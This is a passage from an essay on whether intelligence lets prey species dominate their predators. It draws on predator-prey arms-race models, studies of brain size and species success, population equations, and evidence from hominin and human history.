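In their first model, an animal's fitness is proportional to how long it lives. Prey die from predators or other causes, and predators die from hunger or other causes. Selection is stronger on the prey if the share of prey deaths caused by predators is larger than the share of predator deaths caused by hunger. If foxes cause 10% of rabbit deaths and hunger causes half of fox deaths, a rabbit that is 10% harder to catch lives about 1% longer, while a fox that is 10% better at catching rabbits lives nearly 5% longer. Selection is then about five times as strong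 on the foxes, even though only the rabbits risk their lives in a chase. Selection could also be stronger on the predators of Serengeti wildebeest, if more wildebeest die of starvation than from predators.

In the second model, the animal that runs faster always wins. Both species usually keep evolving to run faster, while the gap between their speeds settles at a constant size. If prey are numerous enough, predators end up faster, and in some cases almost every attack succeeds. Prey never become almost completely safe, because predators that rarely catch anything are under strong selection to improve.

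This model also gives a reason to doubt that a slight improvement will rescue prey that are far behind. Suppose the average fox is faster than the average rabbit by *d* standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals of each species vary. The benefit to a rabbit of a small gain in speed is then proportional to e^(−*d*²/4). At a gap of four standard deviations, a little extra speed reduces a rabbit's chance of losing a chase less than 2% as much as it would if the species were evenly matched, because nearly every fox would still be faster.

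McLean and colleagues kept the numbers of predators and prey fixed and assumed that speed has no drawbacks, so their animals can get faster forever. In reality, a species may respond to its enemy without escalating, as the ecologist Peter Abrams argued in 1986 when he objected to the arms-race analogy. In McLean and colleagues' summary of his argument, for example, prey with better defences may become more numerous. Predators then meet prey more often, which can make up for catching a smaller share of them and leave the predators with little need to improve.

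Predators may also choose to give up a chase. A predator that could get hurt may do best to break off the attack, which Rosalind Humphreys and Graeme Ruxton call the *dicey dinner* principle. A wolf that retreats from a determined cow may simply be looking for an easier meal, so its retreat doesn't necessarily mean it has lost an arms race.

Dawkins and Krebs described several possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other to extinction, as human hunters may have done to large prey that failed to adapt. Both sides may reach a point where further change brings no net benefit. Or the race may continue in cycles, with no stable end.

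### Lions, zebras, cheetahs and impalas

Wilson, Hubel and colleagues (2018), in *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala*, measured how closely real predators and prey match. They put tracking collars on nine lions, seven zebras, five cheetahs and seven impalas in Botswana and recorded more than 5,500 fast runs. Comparing the animals near the top of their recorded ranges gives the predators these advantages:

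| | Cheetah over impala | Lion over zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 44% | 31% |
| Acceleration | 50% | 24% |
| Braking | 73% | 70% |
| Turning | 15% | 10% |

The predators' hind-leg muscle fibres were also about 20% more powerful, although the difference between cheetahs and impalas alone could have been due to chance.

Yet lions and cheetahs fail in about two out of three chases (Hood, 2018, *Big cats in evolutionary arms race with prey*). If the faster animal always won, as in McLean and colleagues' second model, these cats would succeed most of the time. Prey can escape by turning sharply at the last moment. The radius of a turn is the square of the animal's speed divided by its sideways acceleration. If a zebra runs at 8 metres per second and a lion at 12, and both can manage a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the tightest turn has a radius of 8 metres for the zebra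 and 18 metres for the lion.

The zebra also chooses when to turn, and the lion can only react. Wilson and colleagues simulated the last two strides of a hunt, with the predator responding one stride late. Prey running at top speed were easier to catch, because they could not speed up and the predator could predict where they would be. Prey running more slowly had more ways to escape. A zebra may need good judgement to time its turn, but the researchers did not measure this judgement.

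They also changed one animal's athletic ability in the simulation and left the other's the same. When a predator had less than about 80% of its real ability, its success rate fell steeply, towards a level too low to live on. A lion therefore needs to be more athletic than a zebra just to eat regularly.

Zebras and impalas might evolve more powerful muscles, but these would probably put them at a disadvantage in other ways. Slower muscle fibres use less energy, which helps an animal that walks long distances to find food and water. Grazing animals also carry a heavy load of partly digested plants, while lions and cheetahs hunt on empty stomachs. Emily Bennitt, one of the researchers, told Hood that traits that make prey faster could make them worse at foraging.

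None of the collared predators chased a collared zebra or impala during the fieldwork, so the team simulated the hunts. The close match between each predator and its usual prey is consistent with an arms race, but it could also arise because predators hunt the animals they can catch. The simulation predicts that lions would rarely catch impalas in an open chase, and in the wild they take impalas only when a good opportunity comes up.

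### Did brains grow together?

If intelligence were part of an arms race, we would expect the brains of predators and prey to have grown in tandem. The palaeontologist Harry Jerison argued in the 1970s that they had. According to *Predation pressure shapes brain anatomy in the wild*, he concluded from fossils that hoofed mammals evolved larger brains where carnivores were present.

Better fossils give this idea some support. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) combined 34 new skull scans with earlier data. For about ten million years after the extinction of the dinosaurs, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains, so relative brain size fell. It did not differ detectably between plant-eaters and a combined group of meat-eaters and omnivores. During the next epoch, the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago),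 relative brain size rose in both groups, but more among the meat-eaters and omnivores.

An arms race could have produced this joint increase, but so could other pressures on both groups. Bertrand and colleagues attribute it to growing competition as ecosystems filled up, which would include rivalry among predators. Whatever the cause, the predators' larger brains did not give them a final victory, since both groups still exist.

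South America offers a partial check, because it was an island continent for much of this time and had no large placental carnivores, the group that includes cats and dogs. A giant rodent called *Neoepiblema acreensis* lived there several million years ago and weighed about 80 kg. *Small within the largest* (Ferreira, Negri and colleagues, 2020) estimates from a fossil skull that its brain weighed about 47 g, less than half the 114 g expected for a rodent of that size. Its main predators were probably large crocodilians that ambushed prey. The team suggests that a larger brain would have wasted energy in the absence of predators that actively searched for prey.

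This is a single skull that may have lost some of its original volume, although the brain still looks small after a generous correction. Bertrand (2024), in *The virtual brain endocast of Incamys bolivianus*, found no change in the relative brain size of South American mammals over time, but had only a limited sample. *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* reports that relative brain size has increased in some dwarf island species and decreased in others, so living on an island does not always shrink the brain.

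Kondoh's *Linking learning adaptation to trophic interactions* compared 623 pairs of predator and prey species among living fish. Larger-brained predators tended to eat larger-brained prey, which could be due to an arms race or to habitats that are more demanding for both. According to van der Bijl and colleagues, prey also seemed to have larger brains for their size than the fish that ate them. Despite this, they are still prey to those fish.

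### What happens to the numbers

Predators can also respond without evolving, because their numbers depend on how much they catch. Ecologists often start with a model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, and add a limit on the prey's food:

Yearly change in prey = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *aNP*

Yearly change in predators = *eaNP* − *mP*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *N* is the number of prey, and *P* is the number of predators.
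- *r* is the yearly rate at which prey would multiply if they had plenty of food and no predators.
- *K* is the number of prey that the food supply can support.
- *a* is the attack rate, or how efficiently each predator finds and kills prey. Each predator kills *aN* prey a year.
- *e* is the number of new predators that each kill makes possible.
- *m* is the predators' yearly death rate.

The number of predators stays constant when births match deaths. That happens when *eaN* = *m*, so the prey settle at *N* = *m*/(*ea*). The number of prey stays constant when their growth matches what the predators take, so that *r*(1 − *N*/*K*) = *aP*. The predators therefore settle at *P* = (*r*/*a*)(1 − *N*/*K*).

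Suppose *r* = 1, *K* = 1,000, *e* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2. These invented figures give the following results as the attack rate changes:

| Attack rate | Prey | Predators | Prey killed per year | Killed per 100 prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| 0.005 | 400 | 120 | 240 | 60 |
| 0.004 | 500 | 125 | 250 | 50 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attack rate starts at 0.01 and the prey become smart enough to halve it, the number of prey doubles from 200 to 400. The number of predators also rises, from 80 to 120, because they have more prey to live on. The predators now kill 240 prey a year instead of 160. Each prey animal's risk of being killed falls by only a quarter, even though each predator is half as efficient.

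The predators vanish only when the attack rate falls to 0.002, a fifth of its original value. The prey then number 1,000, and food limits them instead. A slight gain in intelligence would not lower the attack rate nearly that far. If the predators evolved to double the attack rate from 0.005 to 0.01, both populations would return to their original sizes.

Better hunting doesn't help the predators as a species either. If they double their original attack rate to 0.02, the prey fall to 100 and the predators to 45. Selection would still favour the better hunters over their rivals, as it favoured the alert hens.

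Prey that kill predators affect the two populations differently from prey that evade them. If the prey's attacks double the predators' death rate to 0.4 while the predators' own attack rate stays at 0.01, the prey again rise to 400, but the predators fall to 60. To eliminate the predators, the prey would have to raise that death rate to 1, five times its original level. They would also have to overcome each animal's temptation to leave the fighting to others.

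The model leaves out the time a real predator needs to eat and digest, which limits how many animals it can kill and can make both populations rise and fall in cycles. It also leaves out that prey can hide, that young animals are easier to catch than adults, and that a small population can die out by chance. It keeps the attack rate fixed until someone changes it, and assumes a larger brain has no drawbacks.

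The model's most important omission for the fox and the henhouse is that predators may have other food. In the model, predators decline when their prey become scarce, which gives the prey a chance to recover. But a fox that can live on voles can kill the last hen without going hungry.

### Digital predators and prey

Computer simulations can let both sides evolve for thousands of generations. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) used a program called Avida, in which each organism is a short piece of code that copies itself with occasional random errors. Prey had to find food on a grid, and predators had to find and kill prey. Organisms could evolve the ability to see objects up to ten squares ahead and act on what they saw.

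The researchers ran 30 populations of prey with predators and 30 without, for about 19,500 prey generations. They measured intelligence as the share of an organism's actions that used information from its sensors. By the end, this share averaged 9.4% among prey that had evolved with predators and 5.0% among those that had evolved without them. The measure is narrow because an organism could use plenty of information and still act badly.

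To test whether the prey had become harder to catch, the team paired predators from the midpoint of each run with prey from earlier and later in the same run. The predators' rate of successful attacks was about a third lower against the latest prey than against the earliest. The team then paired midpoint prey with earlier and later predators, and the later predators caught them more often. Both sides had improved, so testing either one against an unchanging opponent would have exaggerated its progress.

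The predators' use of information rose steadily throughout the runs, while the prey's rose later and more slowly. Yet the prey kept getting harder to catch, even during long periods when they hardly increased their use of information. They did this partly by switching to different behaviour that was no more complex, which Wagner and colleagues call a *strategy chase*. They compare it to a grey moth that becomes safer, but no smarter, by resting on grey trees instead of black ones. This supports Abrams's point that a species can respond to a better enemy without escalating.

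Intelligence that evolved under threat from predators also helped the prey find food. The team put prey that had evolved with predators into new, predator-free environments alongside prey that had evolved without them. The first group typically outnumbered the second at the end of 23 or 24 contests out of 30. This fits the Predatory Intelligence Hypothesis, and it means that counting only escapes from predators can underestimate the value of intelligence.

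Neither side took over, but the researchers had made it impossible for the predators to do so. To keep the number of prey comparable between runs, they programmed every attack to fail when fewer than 700 prey were left. Without that rule, the predators might have eaten all the prey and then starved.

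## Check the record across species

If intelligence generally brings success, smarter species should do better than others across the animal kingdom. A single success story of the kind people often cite, such as rats or crows thriving in cities, means little without the *base rate*, the share of all species, clever or not, that succeed in the same way. In a worldwide collection of 446 attempts to introduce mammals to new places, for example, 343 led to lasting populations. Because about three in four introductions succeed, a clever mammal that does well in a new country is weak evidence that cleverness helps.

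Comparing many species avoids this mistake, but few species have taken the same intelligence tests, so researchers usually compare relative brain sizes instead. Relative brain size is a rough guide to intelligence, especially for distant relatives. According to *Bird brains*, the brains of songbirds and parrots contain about twice as many nerve cells as primate brains of similar size. The results also depend on what counts as success.

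### Settling in new places

Animals that people release in a new place have to find unfamiliar food and avoid unfamiliar predators, so intelligence ought to help them. Sol, Bacher and colleagues tested this in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (2008), using 446 introductions of 66 mammal species. Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often, while absolute brain size made no difference. The link remained after the team allowed for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species uses. Chance alone would then produce a link that strong about 0.5% of the time.

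Some of the 446 introductions involved the same species or close relatives, so they are not all independent tests. If people release one species of deer on fifty islands and it thrives on most of them, we learn much more about that deer than about brains. Sol and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounts for similar results within a species, family, order or region. They still found the link, even after removing the most frequently introduced group, the genus that includes red deer, along with every species that people had introduced only once.

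Earlier research had found the same pattern in birds, first in New Zealand and then worldwide. *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) extended it to reptiles and amphibians, using 561 introductions of 72 species. Species with larger brains relative to their body size were more successful in six of the world's seven major regions. In three of those six, however, the margin of error included no effect, and two of those three had only three recorded failures in total. In Australasia, species with relatively smaller brains did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food there may be too scarce to support a brain that uses a lot of energy.

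They also doubt that intelligence explains the whole pattern. Reptiles and amphibians lack a direct equivalent of the forebrain that supports flexible behaviour in birds and mammals. A larger brain might instead help them by improving their senses or control of movement.

Fish do not follow the pattern. The ecologist John Drake analysed 133 introductions of 17 species and found no link between relative brain size and success, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*. Fish that guard their eggs or bear live young did better than those that leave them unguarded. Species that produce more eggs did worse, which contradicts the classical theory that prolific breeders colonise best, according to the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species*. With only 17 species, Drake could have missed a modest benefit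 of larger brains, but he did find an effect of parental care in a sample of 14.

The advantage may also disappear within a group whose members all have large brains. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, a 2023 study of parrots living wild in the United States, found no evidence that larger-brained species were more likely to establish breeding populations. Only the time since a species first arrived clearly mattered. The analysis did not include how many birds had escaped or how well the local climate suited them.

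The result is different again for birds that reach new places without human help. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* found that bird families with larger brains were no more likely to include island species. Crows and parrots often colonise islands, but so do pigeons and rails, which have small brains. Island birds do tend to have larger brains than their mainland relatives, but mostly because they evolved them after arriving. Someone who looked only at today's island birds could easily make the mistake of thinking that larger brains had helped their ancestors colonise the islands.

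### Survival and steady numbers

Birds with larger brains for their body size also tend to live longer. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) compared 303 wild populations of 224 species and found lower adult mortality in larger-brained species. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) compared 384 species and found that larger-brained ones had longer maximum recorded lifespans, even after accounting for clutch size and other differences.

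A long life does not by itself make a species successful. Suppose 100 adult birds raise 20 young to adulthood each year. Their numbers will fall if more than 20 adults die. A population that raises 50 young a year can lose 50 adults without shrinking. A slow-breeding species can therefore survive only if few of its adults die each year. Larger-brained birds may live longer partly because their intelligence protects them, and partly because the slow breeders among them would have died out if their lives were short.

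Large brains also seem to protect bird populations from bad years. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017) used yearly counts of 126 land species from across North America in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*. Populations of small-brained species fluctuated more where the climate was more variable, while those of large-brained species stayed fairly steady everywhere.

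But migratory species, which avoid the worst season by leaving, also had more stable populations. Brain size, migration and the other traits in the analysis together explained only about 22% of the differences in stability between species. Grouse live all year in harsh, changeable places without especially large brains, as *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out.

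Fristoe and colleagues then used a family tree of 1,288 non-migratory bird species to work out whether large brains or changeable habitats had come first. Large brains had often evolved first, in more stable places, and then helped birds move into changeable ones.

*Slowly but Surely*, a 2025 study of primates, found that young primates survived better in larger-brained species, although we would expect fewer to survive long enough to breed because these species mature later. Brain size had about twice as strong an effect as body size. An average member of a large-brained species therefore need not leave fewer offspring over its lifetime. The invented hen that took an extra year to mature might also leave as many offspring as an ordinary hen if her larger brain kept her alive as a chick, though chicks get far less help from their parents than young primates do.

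Even so, larger-brained primates cannot multiply as quickly as smaller-brained ones. This matters most when something suddenly starts killing more of them.

### Extinction, past and present

Mammals with larger brains relative to their body size are more likely to be endangered. Abelson (2016), in *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals*, found this by comparing the relative brain sizes of several hundred living species with their status on the Red List of threatened species. According to Stanford, small mammals with relatively large brains seemed to be in the most danger.

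Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, looked for the reason by comparing how well several possible chains of cause and effect fitted data from 474 species. In the one that fitted best, species with larger brains had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and both traits were associated with a higher risk of extinction. Once the team had accounted for slow reproduction, brain size itself neither raised nor lowered the risk, except in primates, where species with larger brains were still at greater risk.

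Slow reproduction is dangerous when people start to hunt a species. Suppose one species can grow by up to 30% a year and another by only 5%, and hunters kill 10% of each every year. The first can replace its losses. The second shrinks by about 5.5% a year and loses half its numbers in roughly 12 years. If the second species were clever enough to avoid some of the hunters, it would last longer, but its numbers would still fall unless it avoided about half of them.

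The data fit this explanation, at least for hunting. Among 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, the slower breeders were at greater risk. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no such link among 40 species that were losing habitat but not being exploited, though that sample may be too small to reveal one. They note that earlier work on birds did not find a higher extinction risk in larger-brained species, perhaps because many bird mothers get help feeding their chicks.

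The pattern also varies among mammals. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation* reports that vulnerable species had larger brains among large marsupials but smaller brains among small marsupials. This conflicts with Abelson's finding that small mammals with large brains fare worst.

For most of the past 40 million years, larger brains seem to have protected carnivores from extinction. University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Abelson's later study of 224 species, from ancient bear dogs to modern wolves. Species with larger brains relative to their body size were less likely to die out in any given period, though brain size made little difference among the largest tenth of species. Abelson thinks humans have since reversed the pattern, because intelligence can't make up for a polluted or ruined habitat.

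Human pressure alone may not explain the reversal. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared 50 mammal species that went extinct between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with 291 living ones. Human hunters were spreading around the world during that period, and the climate was changing quickly. Larger-brained species were more likely to survive, even though hunters were probably responsible for at least some of the extinctions.

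The two results may differ because the studies covered different species. The extinct mammals in the 2022 study all weighed at least 11 kg, while Abelson found the greatest danger today among small mammals. Early hunters may also have wiped out many of the large mammals least able to cope with them. And the modern studies use the Red List, so they measure the risk of extinction rather than extinction itself.

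The 2022 study also shows how much the evolutionary relationships between species can affect a result. When Dembitzer and colleagues treated each species as independent, living mammals had brains 83% larger than extinct ones of the same body size. The difference fell to 53% when they accounted for each species' order, and to 14% when they used the full family tree. Much of the original gap came from a few groups, such as sloths and the relatives of armadillos, which have small brains and lost nearly all their large members. Those groups lived mainly in the Americas, where hunters arrived suddenly, so small brains may not have been the main reason their large members died out. Body size also predicted which species disappeared better than brain size did.

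### Range and total weight

In *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size*, Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen (2022) compared 124 species of land carnivores, including cats, dogs, bears and weasels. They found that species with larger brains for their body size had smaller geographic ranges. We would expect the opposite if larger brains helped animals settle in new places. Range matters because a widespread species is usually safer than one confined to a small area.

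Individual animals in the larger-brained species did tend to have larger home ranges, perhaps because a good memory helps them keep track of scattered food. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a large brain helps an animal exploit a complex area it knows, but becomes a burden where food is scarce or unreliable. This is hard to reconcile with the success of larger-brained mammals introduced to new places, although people often release mammals near farms and towns, where food may be easier to find. Geographic range and home range together explained only 12% of the differences in carnivores' relative brain size, so neither is a good predictor of a particular species' brain size.

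A group's total weight shows even less connection with intelligence. The biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo published estimates for most major groups of living things in 2018, and Patrick Schultheiss and his colleagues added one for ants in 2022. Both teams counted only the carbon in the organisms' bodies, so differences in water content don't affect the comparison.

| Group | Carbon (million tonnes) |
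|---|---|
| Bacteria | 70,000 |
| Livestock | 100 |
| Humans | 60 |
| Ants | 12 |
| Wild mammals | 7 |
| Wild birds | 2 |

Ants outweigh all wild mammals and birds put together. Bacteria, which have no brains, outweigh wild mammals by about 10,000 to one. The bacterial figure is very uncertain, because many bacteria live deep underground, but even with a tenfold error, bacteria would still far outweigh wild mammals.

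The groups in these comparisons contain very different numbers of species. There are more than 15,000 known species of ants and only one of humans. Humans, though a single species, outweigh all wild mammals combined by more than eight to one, as people who equate intelligence with success would expect. But livestock outweigh humans and, like chickens, are ecologically successful without being dominant.

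### Chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants

None of these measures shows whether smarter animals have power over others. A more direct test is to look at clever animals that live alongside dangerous ones. Chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants are among the most intelligent animals, so if intelligence reliably brought dominance, their enemies should pose little threat. Three examples are too few to show how often the smarter animal dominates, but one exception would show that it doesn't always.

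In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, leopards hunt chimpanzees. The primatologist Christophe Boesch estimated in 1991 that each chimpanzee faced about 0.3 leopard attacks a year and a 5.5% yearly risk of dying in one. If that risk stayed constant, leopards would kill more than two in five chimpanzees within ten years. The estimate comes from a small number of attacks on one community, so the true risk could be quite different.

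Chimpanzees at Taï rush to help a companion that a leopard has attacked, and sometimes chase the leopard away. At Mahale in Tanzania, researchers watched a group surround a leopard's den, drag out a cub and kill it. Chimpanzees can attack leopards together and are intelligent enough to recognise a cub as easy prey, yet they have not driven leopards out of the forests they share. A leopard they chase off can return later and catch a chimpanzee that is alone.

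In 2001, the biologist Michael Heithaus reported that about 74% of dolphins past infancy in Shark Bay, Western Australia, had scars from shark bites. He estimated that sharks attacked 11–13% of the dolphins each year without killing them. We can't tell from the scars how often attacks succeed, because they leave out the dolphins that died. A population with many scars might live among unusually dangerous sharks or be unusually good at escaping them.

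Heithaus and the ecologist Lawrence Dill found that when tiger sharks were common, the dolphins spent less time feeding in the shallows, even though there were more fish there. This caution probably saves dolphins' lives, but it means the less intelligent animal influences where the more intelligent one eats.

Killer whales, the largest members of the dolphin family, do dominate sharks in some places. Off South Africa they have killed great white sharks and eaten their livers, and other white sharks have then left the area for weeks or months. Killer whales hunt cooperatively and learn from each other, but they can also weigh several times as much as a white shark. Shark Bay's dolphins are much smaller than a large tiger shark. The comparison suggests that intelligence helps far more against an enemy when the clever animal is also bigger.

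Size also helps protect elephants. Lions rarely attack a healthy adult, which can weigh more than twenty times as much as a lion, and elephants often chase lions away from water. Adult rhinos and hippos are also fairly safe from lions, though neither is known for its intelligence. Young elephants have the same kind of brain as adults, but their smaller size gives them less protection. In the Savuti area of Botswana, the film-maker and researcher Dereck Joubert recorded lions killing 74 elephants over four years in the 1990s, most of them not fully grown.

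Intelligence does help elephants protect their young. Karen McComb and her colleagues played recordings of roaring lions to elephant families in Amboseli, Kenya. Male lions are more dangerous to elephants than females, and families led by the oldest females were the best at telling male roars from female ones. When they heard a male, they were more likely to bunch together around their calves. Experience made these families better at defending themselves, but it did not eliminate the threat from lions.

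## Explain why humans are the exception

One lineage of prey came to dominate its predators. Leopards and other carnivores ate the ancestors of modern humans for millions of years, but people now decide where leopards can live. Biologists call humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees *hominins*. Hominin brains roughly tripled in size over the past four million years, so hominins are the best case for the idea that intelligence brings dominance. If larger brains alone had brought this dominance, hominins should have become steadily safer and more powerful as their brains grew.

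### Early humans as prey

At Swartkrans, a cave in South Africa, the palaeontologist C. K. Brain matched two holes in a young hominin's skull to the lower canine teeth of a leopard. The victims of this period included australopithecines, which walked upright but had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. *Computer vision enables taxon-specific identification of African carnivore tooth marks on bone* cites a later evaluation of 27 australopithecine fossils that attributed the damage to hyenas instead of big cats. Hyenas also scavenge, so some of these individuals may have died of other causes.

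Leopards seem to have kept eating hominins after the human genus, *Homo*, appeared. Archaeology's *AI Analyzes Carnivore Tooth Marks on Human Ancestor Fossils* (2025) describes a study of two jaws, about 1.8 million years old, from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. They belonged to *Homo habilis*, an early human with a brain about half the size of a modern one. The researchers trained image-recognition software on tooth marks from known carnivores, and the best system identified more than 90% of test marks correctly. It attributed the marks on both jaws to leopards.

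A follow-up with a different method confirmed the result for only one of the jaws. In *Meta-learning provides a robust framework to discern taxonomic carnivore agency*, Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues (2025) trained software on 1,296 marks made by lions, leopards, hyenas and crocodiles. It gave the two marks on the lower jaw, OH7, an 88–100% probability of coming from a leopard. The single mark on the upper jaw, OH65, scored only 44% in one version and 53% in another, below the team's 70% minimum for a reliable answer. One earlier model had attributed this mark to a wolf, an animal that did not live there.

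The software could also match tooth marks only to living carnivores. Sabre-toothed cats still hunted in East Africa at the time, and a model not trained on their tooth marks has to assign them to some other animal. A tooth mark also cannot prove that the carnivore made the kill. But Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo, who led the work, argues that a leopard eats flesh and would have had little interest in a body that another carnivore had already stripped.

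Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues had expected that *Homo habilis* was no longer regular prey. They suggest that this change came later, or that another hominin living at the same time went through it first. *Homo habilis* had a larger brain than australopithecines did, but that was evidently not enough to keep it safe.

### Did hominins drive out Africa's large carnivores?

East Africa once had many more large carnivores than now, including sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant otters. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) asked whether hominins caused this decline. They used 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species from the past four million years, only nine of which still live in the region. As hominin brains grew, the extinction rate rose among species heavier than 21 kg but did not change among smaller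 ones.

Changes in temperature and rainfall explained the pattern poorly, but the loss of forest explained it about as well as brain size did. Forest cover and brain size had changed so closely together that the team could not separate their effects using the fossils. They therefore looked at Africa today, where large species make up a smaller share of the carnivores in areas that people have altered more. Using the present-day links between that share and climate and forest cover, they calculated that it should have stayed nearly constant without hominins. North America offered another check, because forests shrank there too, but the share of large carnivores rose slightly, from 34–37% to 42–43%.

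Faurby and colleagues think hominins at first took food from carnivores mainly by scavenging or by driving them off their kills. A group that couldn't hunt might still have driven carnivores away by waving thorny branches. Large carnivores live on a few big kills, so each stolen carcass matters to them, while small carnivores eat many small animals and have little worth stealing.

Theft alone would have had to be extensive to drive predators extinct. The earlier population model, with an attack rate of 0.01, had 80 predators. If hominins took half of every kill, each kill would support half as many new predators, and the population would fall to 60. The predators would die out only if hominins took at least four fifths. Real carnivores also competed with each other and lived in small populations that could vanish by chance, so smaller thefts might have been enough to wipe out some species.

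Other researchers accept the link with brain size but not the explanation. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* argues that hominins hunted small and medium-sized animals themselves and pushed carnivores out by competing for prey. Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2020), in *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens*, reject the link. They reviewed the arguments for early human-driven extinctions in Africa, found problems in how researchers had analysed and interpreted the data, and concluded that there was "no compelling empirical evidence" that such extinctions occurred.

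Two details support the sceptics. The comparison with today's Africa relies on the few large carnivores that survived, which may respond to climate differently from those that died out. In the best-fitting model, hominins affect carnivores for the whole four million years, although the oldest known stone tools date from 3.3 million years ago and the earliest of these hominins had brains smaller than 500 cubic centimetres, about a third of the later size. Any two trends that run in the same direction for that long will correlate. Hominins may well have harmed some large carnivores, especially after they began to hunt, but the fossils don't show that growing intelligence gave them power over predators.

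### Large brains without dominance

Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of people today. They used fire, hunted large animals and could kill a lion. A cave lion skeleton from Siegsdorf in Germany, about 48,000 years old, has damage from a wooden spear. Yet genetic evidence suggests that only a few thousand Neanderthals were breeding at any one time across Europe and western Asia. Hyenas carried the remains of several into Guattari Cave in Italy, though they may have scavenged the bodies. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens*, whose brains were no larger, had spread into their territory.

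*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Long before farming, people had settled every continent except Antarctica and had probably helped to exterminate many large mammals. So the writer David Chapman, quoted in a reply to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, exaggerates when he claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Still, there were only a few million people when farming began, compared with more than eight billion now, even though their brains were as large as ours.

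Most of the increase in human power therefore came after brains had stopped growing. Something else must have changed, or a large brain must have needed something else before it could give humans much power.

### Fire, weapons and cooperation

Fire would have helped hominins at night, when leopards and lions do much of their hunting. It also makes food easier to digest, which would have helped feed a large brain. At Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, archaeologists found burnt bone and ash about a million years old, too deep inside for a bushfire to be a likely cause. The oldest good evidence that people could light a fire, instead of collecting one from a natural blaze, is about 400,000 years old and comes from Barnham in England. People there had brought in pyrite, which gives off sparks when struck with flint. Fire may have made camps much safer, but Neanderthals also had it, and their population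 stayed small.

Thrown weapons let a weak animal hurt a strong one from a distance. The anthropologist Neil Roach and his colleagues found that the human shoulder stores energy like a stretched spring as the arm goes back, and that *Homo erectus* had the anatomy for this nearly two million years ago. An adult male chimpanzee, though far stronger, throws at about a third of the speed of a good 12-year-old baseball pitcher. Stones and sticks rarely survive in a form that shows whether anyone threw them, so the shoulder is evidence of the ability but not of how people used it.

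Weapons also make it easier for a group to fight together. If the imaginary herd of 200 could throw stones from a distance, and this cut the risk of attacking from 2% to 0.2%, selection would favour joining in at an average relatedness of about 0.01, roughly that of a hyena clan, instead of 0.16. If it cut the risk more than thirtyfold, each attacker would gain more protection for herself than she risked, whatever happened to the others. A spear can therefore make attacking worthwhile for each individual, which extra intelligence could not do for the cattle.

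Two commenters on the LessWrong post disagree about which invention mattered most. One says that intelligence becomes much more useful once a species can make better weapons than other animals have, and suggests a bow and arrow is enough. The other thinks shelter and food storage came first and made the weapons possible.

People also cooperate in much larger groups than their family ties would predict. The anthropologist Kim Hill and his colleagues compared 32 hunter-gatherer societies and found that most members of a camp were not close relatives. Among the Turkana, herders in East Africa, hundreds of mostly unrelated men may join a raid on a neighbouring people, at considerable risk to each. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that some men desert and the community punishes them with beatings and fines.

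The same punishment would be too dangerous for any one animal in a herd. The Turkana can punish deserters because they agree beforehand on what counts as cowardice, discuss each case and act together, so no punisher faces the deserter alone. This depends on language and on rules that each generation teaches the next. But the Turkana are modern people, so we can't infer from their customs when hominins first behaved this way.

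### Knowledge that no individual could invent

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that cumulative culture explains human power better than individual intelligence does. If he is right, intelligent people should struggle badly when they lose access to the knowledge they need.

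That happened to the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills in 1861, when they were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior with a companion, John King. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo themselves, but did not know the full method of preparing it. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They ate large amounts and grew steadily weaker, and Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party came.

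Henrich also discusses Sir John Franklin's expedition, which became trapped in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. All the remaining men died, although Inuit families had lived in the region for generations. This is a less clear test, because more than a hundred sick and hungry men would have strained the local supply of game whatever they knew. But when Roald Amundsen wintered on the island with six companions in 1903, he learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and his crew did well.

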